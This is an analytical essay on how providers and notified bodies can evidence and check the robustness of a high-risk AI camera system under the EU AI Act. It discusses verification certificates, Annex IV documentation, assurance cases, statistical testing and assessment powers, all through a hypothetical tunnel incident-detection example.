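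Defenders of formal methods have better replies to the objection that a verifier may itself be wrong than to any other. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and used a separate program to prove that its code is correct. Some verifiers can already write out their proofs for a simpler program to check, and Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term requirement for the competition. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for floating-point rounding. The tunnel provider can also run two independently written verifiers, and should first test both on tasks with known answers.

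### Changes after the proof

A certificate applies to one exact set of network parameters. The provider has to run the verifier again if it retrains the network, even on a few new clips. It also has to do so if it compresses the network to fit a cheaper processor in the tunnel, because lower precision changes every calculation. According to AESIA, a verifier can allow for a different order of calculation only if each operation rounds correctly under IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic.

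The retest that ISO's draft recommends after such a change is a sensible minimum, but testing a sample of inputs can't prove that the certified bound still holds. The certificate covers only the old version, so the provider's file should not present it as current, even if it includes test results for the new version.

Verification is easy to repeat where it works. Unlike a red-team result, a sound proof does not go out of date as attackers improve, and for a small network the provider can run the verifier automatically on every new version. For an assessor to repeat the run, the technical documentation needs to include the exact network file, the property in machine-readable form, the verifier and its version, the hardware and arithmetic used, and the list of inputs for which the verifier returned "unknown".

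## Arguing from documentation

An assessor who did not watch the tunnel system's tests knows them only through the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover what test scores cannot measure, such as the reason for the 15-second limit or the plan for a failed camera. Its value as evidence depends on what it contains and how well the provider connects that content to the claim.

### What Annex IV requires

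Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents of the file. In the text on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, these points matter most for robustness:

| Point | Required content | Example for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Key design choices, with reasons, assumptions and trade-offs | Why the provider rejected a ten-second delay that would have reduced false alarms from glare |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | The tunnels, cameras and dates behind the clips |
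| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data and its main characteristics, robustness metrics, test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible | The smoke test, from plan to result |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Checks on downloaded models |
| 3 | Limits of performance, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Smoke too thick for the cameras |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the provider uses the miss rate and not the overall error rate |
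| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of the solutions adopted | Every robustness measure, for now |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring performance after the sale | How the provider will notice soot on the lenses |

The word "all" in point 2(g) helps an assessor because a provider that ran the held-out test five times and filed only the passing report has left out four reports. However, Annex IV does not mention sample sizes or confidence limits. A signed page stating that the system missed 2.0% of incidents and passed would arguably satisfy the wording, even though the upper confidence limit for the 40-camera system was above 3%.

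Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that notified bodies must accept the simplified templates. The system still has to be just as robust, so a small tunnel provider that uses the simplified form should keep the full test records that support it.

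### What a document can show

For some facts, a record made at the time is the best evidence available. A dated test plan shows that the provider set the 3% threshold before the test. Meeting minutes show who accepted one undetected incident a year, and why. A wiring diagram shows that the designers planned an alarm for a dead video feed.

None of these records shows how the system behaves, so somebody has to unplug a camera to find out whether the alarm sounds. Records of the organisational measures that Article 15(4) requires are limited in the same way, since a staff rota shows that two operators were on duty but not that either was watching the screens.

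Documents are better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was impressive, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. That figure alone gives a reader good reason to doubt the model's results for women. If half the patients had been female, the reader would still need test results for women before trusting the model.

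### Records of a sound process

Two European standards written for the Act deal with the provider's process. EN 18286 covers quality management, and the draft prEN 18228 covers risk management.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 covers design, verification, data, system changes and monitoring after the sale. The provider must write a strategy for complying with each of the Act's essential requirements, including robustness. It may rely on harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions. The draft gives the example of a fall-detector manufacturer that develops its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment. The tunnel provider is in a similar position until a robustness standard exists. The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. The catalogue gave 4 August as the publication date but did not yet list the standard as harmonised.

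The risk management draft from CEN-CENELEC places a written test plan in the provider's risk management file. It also covers test reports, verifying that risk controls work, and judging the overall residual risk. An assessor could use the plan to check that the provider set the threshold before getting the result. But the draft defines a test completion report as a summary of the testing, and a note adds that the report "may contain statistical analysis". The tunnel provider could meet that definition by reporting "40 misses in 2,000 clips" without mentioning the shared cameras.

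A provider can follow both standards and still sell a system that fails in smoke. D'Amour and colleagues found that models produced by the same process could perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in stress tests. Two such versions of the tunnel system would have nearly identical process records, though only one might detect a car without hazard lights.

In *5 Criteria for Credibility*, Jackson (2013) calls an argument from process an argument by "delegation", with "minimal credibility". He accepts such arguments from consumers but not from producers. A tunnel owner who cannot test the software may have to rely on the provider's procedures, but the provider can test the software and so cannot give the same reason for relying on them.

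This is slightly too strong for the Act, which requires robustness throughout the system's life. An update that the provider will release in two years has no test results yet, so the provider's procedure for retesting updates is the only evidence about that version. A bad process is also evidence. For example, if nobody recorded which clips went into training, an assessor has good reason to distrust the held-out score.

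### The parts of an assurance case

A provider can file every record in Annex IV and still leave the reader to work out why they add up to a robust system. An assurance case sets out that reasoning. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. It has these parts:

- **Claim:** the statement the provider wants the reader to accept.
- **Argument:** the steps that lead from the evidence to the claim.
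- **Evidence:** test reports, proofs, logs and other records.
- **Assumptions:** statements the argument relies on without proving them.
- **Defeaters:** reasons why a step might fail even if the evidence is genuine.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Regulators therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their own controls. The AI Act puts the tunnel provider in a similar position.

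The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw one. In a GSN diagram, claims are called "goals", the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones is a "strategy", and evidence is a "solution". Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications.

AMLAS, from the University of York, applies GSN to machine learning. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces records and ends with a template argument that the developer completes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process generates.

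Several AMLAS rules would have prevented problems described earlier. Developers must set robustness requirements as well as performance requirements. A separate team collects verification data to try to break the model, and hides it from the developers so they cannot fix individual cases. The developers must also write down their assumptions and check that they hold while the system is in use. For example, if a self-driving car's pedestrian detector assumes daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

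AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that somebody else has set the right requirements for it. In the tunnel, the 3% threshold depends on the road radar, so the radar needs its own argument. Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the test platform and environment represent real operation, but they do not develop that part of the argument, which is the hardest part for the smoke claim.

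### A case for the smoke claim

Suppose the provider has now run a larger paired test, with 3,200 pairs of clips at each density of smoke. At every density, the upper limit on the rise in the miss rate is just under the permitted 3 percentage points. The smoke in these clips is simulated, and the provider has compared it with theatrical smoke in 100 filmed pairs. A short assurance case could look like this:

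The claim is that, with 95% confidence, the miss rate in smoke that leaves at least 50 metres of visibility is at most 3 percentage points higher than in normal conditions.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system passed the test | Signed report with the limit for each density | The labels record the start of each incident correctly |
| Nobody fitted the threshold to the result | Test plan dated before the test, and a log of every run | The log is complete |
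| Simulated smoke affects the system as real smoke does | 100 filmed pairs, with the same misses in both kinds of smoke | Theatrical smoke resembles smoke from a fire |
| The clips represent the tunnels in which customers will use the system | List of clips by tunnel, camera and date | Future tunnels resemble those on the list |
| Customers receive the version that passed | Matching file fingerprints | Installers leave the settings alone |

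The argument depends most on the step about representative clips, which extends the result from old recordings to tunnels that nobody has filmed. The only evidence for this step is a list. By contrast, an assessor can check the pass by repeating the calculation and the version by comparing two files, and a small experiment supports the step about simulated smoke.

Suppose the assessor finds from the list that every smoke clip, simulated or real, comes from a single tunnel. That tunnel has white walls and modern lamps, and its fans push smoke along the road. In a tunnel that extracts smoke through the ceiling, the smoke may gather directly in front of the cameras. Every figure in the signed report is still correct, but the argument no longer supports a claim about other tunnels.

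Adding clips from the same tunnel would not help, because they contain no information about how much tunnels differ, so the provider could not tell whether the tunnel it filmed was easier or harder than average. If the rise were normally distributed across all tunnels, with a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, it would exceed 3 points in about 31% of them.

The quickest fix is to narrow the intended domain to tunnels with similar walls, lamps and ventilation, but the provider would lose some customers. It could also test more widely. By the zero-failure formula, it would need to test 29 randomly chosen tunnels and find all of them within the limit to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of tunnels are within it. Each would need its own large test. A smoke test at each new site before the system goes live may be more practical, although it would have to be smaller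 and could detect only large differences.

A formal method does not guarantee that anyone notices the gap. In AMLAS, developers check their data against requirements they wrote themselves. If those requirements list smoke densities and vehicle types but no range of tunnels, the single-tunnel data passes. Hawkins and colleagues do recommend varied sources to avoid systematic errors, so a careful user would probably catch the problem. They also show that a sign detector faces 16,856 combinations of conditions from just 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. Few datasets can cover them all, so Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

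### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. Leveson (2011), the best-known critic of such cases, objects mainly to the resulting confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Someone arguing that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She also objects to writing the case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive.

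Critics often cite the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), which investigated the loss for the British government, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and it missed the main dangers. According to passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

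The two sides draw different lessons from the same review. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident because they created a culture of paperwork. Yet the review also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. On that reading, the failure lay in how people produced this particular safety case. The review seems to support the second lesson better, but that lesson is of little help to an assessor, who sees the finished document and not the care that went into it.

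Leveson has also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any kind of regulation. A useful comparison would have to be between similar sites with and without safety cases.

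Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom also helped write AMLAS, reject the complaint that developers produce safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

One remedy is to make the search for objections, or defeaters, part of the assurance work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for defeaters, and its developers held two workshops with British defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany to find them. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the writers to search for defeaters systematically and record how they resolved each one. Reviewers can also build a countercase,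 which argues that the main claim is false. In the tunnel example, someone would have to argue that the system fails in smoke. That person would probably look for tunnels unlike the one tested, and would soon notice that the test covered only one tunnel.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, holds that work on an argument can stop only when the argument is indefeasible, meaning that no new information would change the verdict. Nobody can fully establish this for a camera system, since an unusual fire could always reveal something new. In practice, the test is whether competent reviewers have run out of realistic objections and the file contains an answer to every objection they raised.

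Independent review is a sensible safeguard but not a sufficient one. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser for the Nimrod, and *The Nimrod Review* found that it shared responsibility for the failure. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, also criticised audits that covered only the process, and safety cases that lacked input from the people who operated the aircraft. His review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least prompt writers to look for danger. For the tunnel, a useful reviewer would need access to the clip list and the authority to delay the sale, and should talk to control-room staff.

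### Confidence in an argument as a number

The 95% in the smoke claim applies only to the test. Some researchers want a similar figure for the whole argument, including steps that rest on judgement.

Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, reviewed twelve techniques for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument. Most use either Bayesian networks, which derive the probability of a conclusion from those of its premises, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. Graydon and Holloway modified the developers' examples and obtained implausible results from nine of the techniques. They had no suitable example to modify for the other three.

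One example concerns a system with 21 hazards. The analyst rates how sufficient the evidence is for each, and the technique combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

| Version of the argument | Score for overall safety |
|---|---|
| Good evidence on nearly all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| The evidence on one hazard turns out to be bad | 0.765 |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

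Bad evidence about one hazard hardly changes the score, even though that hazard could kill people. If 19 hazards are then described as one, the score falls sharply, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. In another technique, lowering the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%.

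The tunnel case has a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of four steps but, after discovering the single tunnel, only 10% confident in a fifth, that the clips are representative. The average is 78%, which sounds reassuring. Multiplying the figures gives 8%, which is more sensible, but the product depends on how finely the writer divides the argument. Five steps at 95% give 77%. If the writer splits one of them into three, each also at 95%, the result drops to 70% even though the evidence hasn't changed. Multiplication also assumes that the steps fail independently.

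Graydon and Holloway found little evidence on whether a technique that fails on extreme cases may still work well on ordinary ones, as supporters could argue. In one experiment with 31 master's students, the technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they repeated a judgement. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this is only their opinion. A proper test would check whether different analysts get similar numbers for the same system, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

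Assurance 2.0 takes a more cautious approach, calculating probabilities only for arguments that reviewers already consider sound. Its developers see these probabilities as mainly useful for less critical systems and for weighing small remaining doubts. The smoke case would get no probability while the single-tunnel objection remained unresolved. This order seems right, because an assessor can investigate a specific objection but can do little with an overall score of 78%.

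### Proposals for the AI Act

Annex IV does not require an assurance case, but a provider could include one in the detailed description of its solutions under point 7. Several recent proposals would make this easier.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the Act's duties to concrete checks, sorted by type of verification and lifecycle stage. The map is meant for providers, notified bodies and authorities to share. For the tunnel, a review of the clip list and a test of the trained model would be separate entries under robustness, so an assessor could see if a provider had supported a claim about behaviour only with paperwork. The map does not supply the argument that connects the checks to the claim.

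*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws on work on safety arguments and causal models, and cites an analysis by Matsuno that uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to break down the requirements of the EU's AI regulation. A shared structure would help an assessor compare two tunnel systems, but a provider could fill in a template without thinking about its own tunnels.

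*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (August 2026) proposes using AI agents to generate assurance cases from retrieved documents. The framework was designed for the Cyber Resilience Act, which may also apply to the tunnel software. Automatic drafting could save a small provider weeks of work and keep the case up to date after each retraining. But it also makes it easy to produce a long, fluent argument that nobody in the company has thought through, which was much of the problem with the Nimrod safety case. The paper also cites earlier work that used AI to generate defeaters. A tunnel provider would probably be safer starting with these, because its engineers can check each objection against the clips and discard those that are wrong.

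## How an assessor checks the evidence

An assessor can check a provider's claims and records in four steps, each usually more expensive than the last. The assessor first checks that the file is complete, then looks for evidence behind every claim, repeats the provider's results, and finally runs a fresh test. Stopping early is risky because a complete file can still contain a claim without evidence, and a provider can repeat a result perfectly on test clips that are too easy.

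### Completeness and coverage

The assessor checks completeness mostly by comparing the file with the list in Annex IV. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the Act's requirements into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider has drawn up technical documentation. A "yes" may mean only that a document exists, so the assessor should also look for gaps within the documents. If the tunnel system's test logs are numbered 1 to 9 and number 6 is missing, the provider has to explain why.

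For the second step, an assessor can use the map in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, which divides the Act's duties into 11 groups and 48 smaller requirements and links them to 66 checks. Each check is either a control, which examines a process or safeguard, or a test, which measures behaviour. The robustness group has seven:

| Check | Type | Example for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
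| Stress testing | Test | Every camera sends video at once |
| Drift detection | Test | Soot gradually darkens the picture |
| Chaos engineering | Test | Engineers deliberately cut a network link |
| Red teaming | Test | A printed panel hides a lorry |
| Model calibration | Test | Detections with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time |
| Fail-over architecture | Control | A second server takes over |
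| Human fallback | Control | The control room can close the lane |

The distinction is useful because a provider may have only a control where the claim needs a test, as with the wiring diagram for the dead-feed alarm. But the provider could complete all seven checks without proving either of its main claims, since none of the checks requires a certified bound or a miss rate with a confidence limit.

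The map's worked example comes from Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, and covers software that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside connected vehicles. Engineers tested early models under heavy simulated network traffic and attacked the system with artificial manipulations, including some aimed at the protocol that synchronises clocks. Low-confidence detections go to a person. Other entries are instructions for future work, such as ensuring that the software can fall back on simple rules if the model fails, so an assessor would have to separate what the engineers had done from what they planned. The example also gives no detection rate or pass mark, so it shows how to organise evidence but not whether the system is robust.

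It is not a model of a legal assessment either, because no conformity assessment under the Act currently applies to AI in vehicles, which fall under Section B of Annex I (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026).

### Repeating the provider's results

The easiest way to check a result is to recalculate it from the raw log. An assessor who has the number of misses and a list of cameras can work out the upper limit on the tunnel system's miss rate in minutes. The limit is about 3.2%, and a provider that reported 2.6% ignored that its 2,000 clips came from only 40 cameras.

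Rerunning the test takes longer, because the assessor needs the clips and a working copy of the system. The results should match clip by clip as well as in total. If both runs miss 40 clips but the second misses 15 that the first did not, the provider may have supplied a different version of the system, or the system may behave randomly.

The assessor also has to check the labels, and a small sample can leave enough errors undetected to change the verdict. If the clips are treated as independent, the provider's test allows at most 47 misses. The provider reported 40, so eight more would change the verdict. If the assessor watches 300 randomly chosen clips from the 1,960 recorded as successes and finds no mistake, the assessor still cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that 17 of the remaining clips are misses, which would bring the total to 57. To rule out eight mislabeled misses with the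 same confidence, the assessor would have to watch about 610 clips and find no mistake.

### Sealed and witnessed tests

Rerunning a test on the same clips also repeats any bias in how the provider chose them. A sealed test avoids this by using clips that the developers have never seen:

1. The assessor, or a laboratory it trusts, collects and labels clips from tunnels in the intended domain.
2. The provider freezes the system and records a fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
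3. The assessor runs the test once, on a machine without a network connection, so that the clips cannot reach the developers.
4. The provider learns the score but does not receive the clips.

Suppose the sealed set has 500 independent clips. A system with a true miss rate of 2% should miss about ten, and has a slightly less than 5% chance of missing 16 or more. The assessor could therefore investigate any system that misses 16 or more. This rule would flag a system with a true miss rate of 4% about 85% of the time, but would flag one with a true miss rate of 3% less than half the time.

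A set of 500 clips is too small to replace the provider's own test. To prove the 3% claim on these clips alone, the system could miss no more than eight, and a system with a true miss rate of 2% would meet that limit only about one time in three. The system may also score badly because the new tunnels are harder than the old ones, but if they lie within the intended domain, the provider cannot dismiss the result for that reason.

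A sealed test set, like any other, loses value with repeated use, so the assessor should limit the number of attempts and replace the clips from time to time.

In a witnessed test, the provider operates the equipment while the assessor watches. The assessor should choose the conditions on the day, check the fingerprint, and take away a copy of the raw log. In a closed tunnel, for example, the assessor could decide where to park the van and how thick to make the smoke. But few trials fit in a day. Even if the system detects the van in 20 out of 20 trials, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 14%. A witnessed test is better suited to checking that the provider's staff and equipment perform as the file describes than to estimating the miss rate.

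Other EU product laws already use similar arrangements. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN/CLC/TR 17894, 2024) describes procedures in which a notified body takes responsibility for tests on each product or checks samples at random intervals. Random samples work well for factory goods, where one unit may have a bad weld. Copies of the tunnel software are identical, so an assessor would learn more by sampling installations, whose lenses, lamps and settings differ.

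### Signs of weak evidence

Some faults leave traces that an assessor can look for before paying for a new test:

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is much better on the provider's clips than on others | The developers tuned the system to the test set | Run a sealed test and ask who could open the test clips, and when |
| The report uses a different metric from the dated plan | The planned metric gave a worse result | Recalculate the planned metric from the raw counts |
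| The file contains one test run, and it passed | The provider left out failed runs | Compare the file with the computer's usage records |
| The test report does not identify the version | The provider sells a different version | Compare fingerprints on an installed unit |

None of these signs proves dishonesty. Suppose one run of the tunnel test takes six hours, the usage records show 30 hours of testing, and the file reports only one run. The other four runs may have been equipment checks, so the assessor should ask for their logs before drawing a conclusion.

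Matching fingerprints can also mislead an assessor if they cover only the neural network. If an installer raises the alarm cut-off to reduce false closures, the fingerprint still matches, but the system misses more incidents. The fingerprint therefore has to include the settings, or the provider has to test the whole range of settings that installers may use.

### Powers under Annex VII

A notified body has legal powers to carry out these checks, set out in the text on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. They go progressively deeper into the system:

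1. **Documents.** The notified body examines the technical documentation.
2. **Datasets.** Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, which may be remote.
3. **Further evidence.** It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests.
4. **Its own tests.** If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
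5. **The model.** It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

The notified body then either issues a certificate, which must identify the system, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data fails the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The provider of a certified system must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

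The assessor periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may retest certified systems during those audits. The provider must give the assessor access to the premises where design, development and testing take place. Audits can uncover problems that can't be found in the file, such as a test engineer who has never seen the written test plan.

### Evidence that needs the model's parameters

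The order of these powers affects which evidence a notified body can repeat:

| Evidence | What repeating it requires | Step in Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out and smoke tests | Clips, labels and a working copy | 2 to 4 |
| Printed panels made by a red team | The panels and a working copy | 3 and 4 |
| Randomised smoothing | Many runs of the smoothed model | 3 and 4 |
| White-box attack | The model's parameters | 5 |
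| Interval or Lipschitz certificate | The model's parameters | 5 |

White-box attacks and most certificates are the hardest results to judge from a report. An assessor can check a miss rate against the counts reported with it, but a faulty attack or verifier can make a vulnerable model's report look the same as a robust model's.

An assessor can check a successful attack without the model's parameters by playing the provider's altered clips to a working copy. If the provider's search found no attack, the assessor has no clips to test and would need the parameters to try a better search. Similarly, anyone with a working copy can confirm a counterexample, but checking a proof that none exists requires the parameters.

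Two workarounds help a little. The notified body could write its own attack program and require the provider to run it as a further test while an assessor watches. It could also train a substitute network on the provider's data and check whether attacks on the substitute fool the real system. If they do, it has found a weakness, but if they fail, that is little evidence of robustness, because attacks often transfer poorly from one network to another.

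Providers have good reason to protect their parameters, since a leaked copy would help competitors and attackers. But Annex VII does not stop a provider from offering access earlier, for example on a locked computer at its own premises. A provider that relies on a certificate should offer this access. Otherwise the notified body would be right to give the certificate little weight, or to argue that it can be verified only with access to the parameters.

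### Competence and capacity of notified bodies

A notified body needs the skills to use these powers. Article 31 of the Act requires it to have permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. If it hires outside specialists, it must be competent to evaluate their work. It must also be independent of the provider and may not do consultancy work that would conflict with that independence.

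Accreditation is the usual way to show competence. A national accreditation body checks the organisation against an international standard for the work it does, and CEN-CENELEC's report lists these standards by activity:

| Activity | Standard for the organisation | Example for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measuring the miss rate in smoke |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Judging whether an installation matches its design |
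| Certifying products | ISO/IEC 17065 | Deciding whether the system conforms |
| Certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing the provider's procedures |

The report identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the association of European accreditation bodies chose the same standard for the Annex VII procedure because that procedure covers technical documentation as well as management. They add that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not show competence to assess technical systems. None of these general standards guarantees that a notified body can design a good attack on a neural network, so a provider should ask who would design the attacks.

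The number of notified bodies designated under the Act is uncertain. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. But designation requires a separate decision by a national authority, so the announcement does not establish that any notified body existed at that point. The reliable source is the public list that the European Commission's *Article 35* text requires the Commission to maintain, which must also show the activities each body may carry out.

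For regulated products, the Omnibus should increase capacity by admitting bodies already notified under product laws. Future of Life Institute's copy of the text also provides for a single application and a joint procedure where the product law allows them. A faster application process will not give a notified body expertise in neural networks, which it may lack even after decades of testing lifts.

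### Testing the product or auditing the process

Medical devices offer a precedent for how notified bodies assess software. Under the EU's old medical device directives, a manufacturer could legally choose a route based on examining a sample design and then checking production or finished products. According to CEN-CENELEC's report, notified bodies nevertheless expected makers of software devices to undergo an audit of their full quality system as well. The makers therefore stopped using the product-based routes. The current regulations do not require a full audit for all software devices, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no software manufacturer that had chosen to do without one.

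The notified bodies reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so an assessor has to examine how the company develops and monitors it. This is a good reason to audit the process, which also governs later updates, but not to skip the tests, because the tunnel provider can bound its system's miss rate without filming every possible incident.

Jacobs and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the AI Act. They argue that a single inspection of a black-box or continuously learning system is inconclusive, and that an assessment should cover the organisation behind the system and continue while the system is in use. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an institutional interest in outside assessment, though the article states that it does not necessarily reflect the body's views.

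By their criteria, Annex VII does fairly well because it combines an audit, an examination of the system and later surveillance. Their main criticism was that some product laws did not require an audit of the quality system for AI in regulated products. They also feared that the proposed Omnibus would add the audit but remove the power to examine and test the AI itself. The final text addresses both objections by requiring the audit and later surveillance, and by keeping the notified body's access to data, tests and, as a last resort, the model.

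They identified two gaps that remain. First, most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment under the device rules, even if they pose a high risk. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to AI used as a safety component in such a device. Second, internal control has no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. This gap directly affects the tunnel system.

### Internal control

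The best argument for internal control, the procedure in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), is that the tunnel provider's engineers have the parameters, the training data and the records of failed runs. They can repeat a white-box attack or a proof without asking permission, and they know the system's weak points better than an outside assessor could. Self-assessment is also common in EU product law, and requiring third-party assessment for every Annex III system now could create a long queue.

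However, the people with the best access also have the most to gain from a pass. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality management system. A provider could then let its monitoring lapse without breaching Annex VI, although its other duties under the Act would continue.

Using a notified body reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, since the provider is the body's customer. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessments to private bodies under contract to providers. Still, a notified body can lose its designation, and it is less invested in a particular product than the team that built it.

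Internal control is adequate for checking the file and recalculating results, if the people doing it do not report to the sales manager. It is much weaker for the fresh test, because a company cannot easily keep the test clips secret from its own staff. The tunnel provider could pay an accredited testing laboratory to run a sealed test, even though the Act does not require one. That would cost far less than a full third-party assessment and give the tunnel's owner at least one result the provider did not produce.

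### Powers after the sale

Once a system is on the market, Article 74 of the Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant to their task. They can also obtain the source code on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

The term "source code" fits neural networks poorly. The code may be a few hundred lines that many companies share, while the parameters determine whether the system detects a lorry. Annex VII explicitly mentions parameters but Article 74 does not, so a provider could dispute a request for them under Article 74. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also allows the authority to demand access to embedded software where necessary, and to buy a product and reverse-engineer it.

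The Omnibus uses broader wording for the systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. According to Future of Life Institute's copy, the Office may order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep relevant data and documents. It may also appoint independent experts. The tunnel system is outside the Office's remit.

An authority first needs a reason to investigate. Providers must report serious incidents, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* describes as including death, serious damage to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such reports are a poor measure of the tunnel system's miss rate. At the 3% threshold, the cameras miss 12 incidents a year and the radar catches all but one of these on average, so most misses harm nobody. If the cameras' miss rate doubled, an average of two incidents a year would escape both the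 cameras and the radar, but two or more would also escape both in about 26% of years at the threshold. The authority would need the operating logs, which record every incident that the radar caught and the cameras missed.

Repeating the original test years later also depends on what the provider has kept. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the test clips may show faces and number plates, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* calls for deletion rules that respect data protection law. If the provider deletes the clips after two years, an authority investigating in the third year can recalculate the miss rate from the log but cannot check the log against the footage.

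## Combining the evidence into a decision

No single kind of evidence covers all of Article 15, so an assessor has to combine results that rest on different assumptions:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Key assumption | What it cannot show | What an assessor needs to recheck it | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The failure rate in normal conditions is below a limit | The test cases are a random sample of future ones | Performance in other conditions or under attack | Raw results by camera, the clips, a working copy | 15(1) |
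| Test on shifted or degraded data | The performance drop in a named condition is within a limit | The test data resembles the real condition | Performance in conditions nobody tested | The same, plus the method of altering the data | 15(4) |
| Attack | An attack works, or a stated effort found none | The attackers were skilled and the threat model is realistic | That no attack exists | The altered inputs and a working copy, or the parameters for a new white-box search | 15(5) |
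| Certified bound | No change within a defined set alters the output | The set covers the real disturbances and the verifier is sound | Performance outside the set | The parameters, the property and the verifier | 15(4) and 15(5) |
| Documentation | The provider made certain choices and has certain procedures | The records are complete and staff follow them | How the system behaves | The records, the staff and the premises | All three, especially 15(4) |

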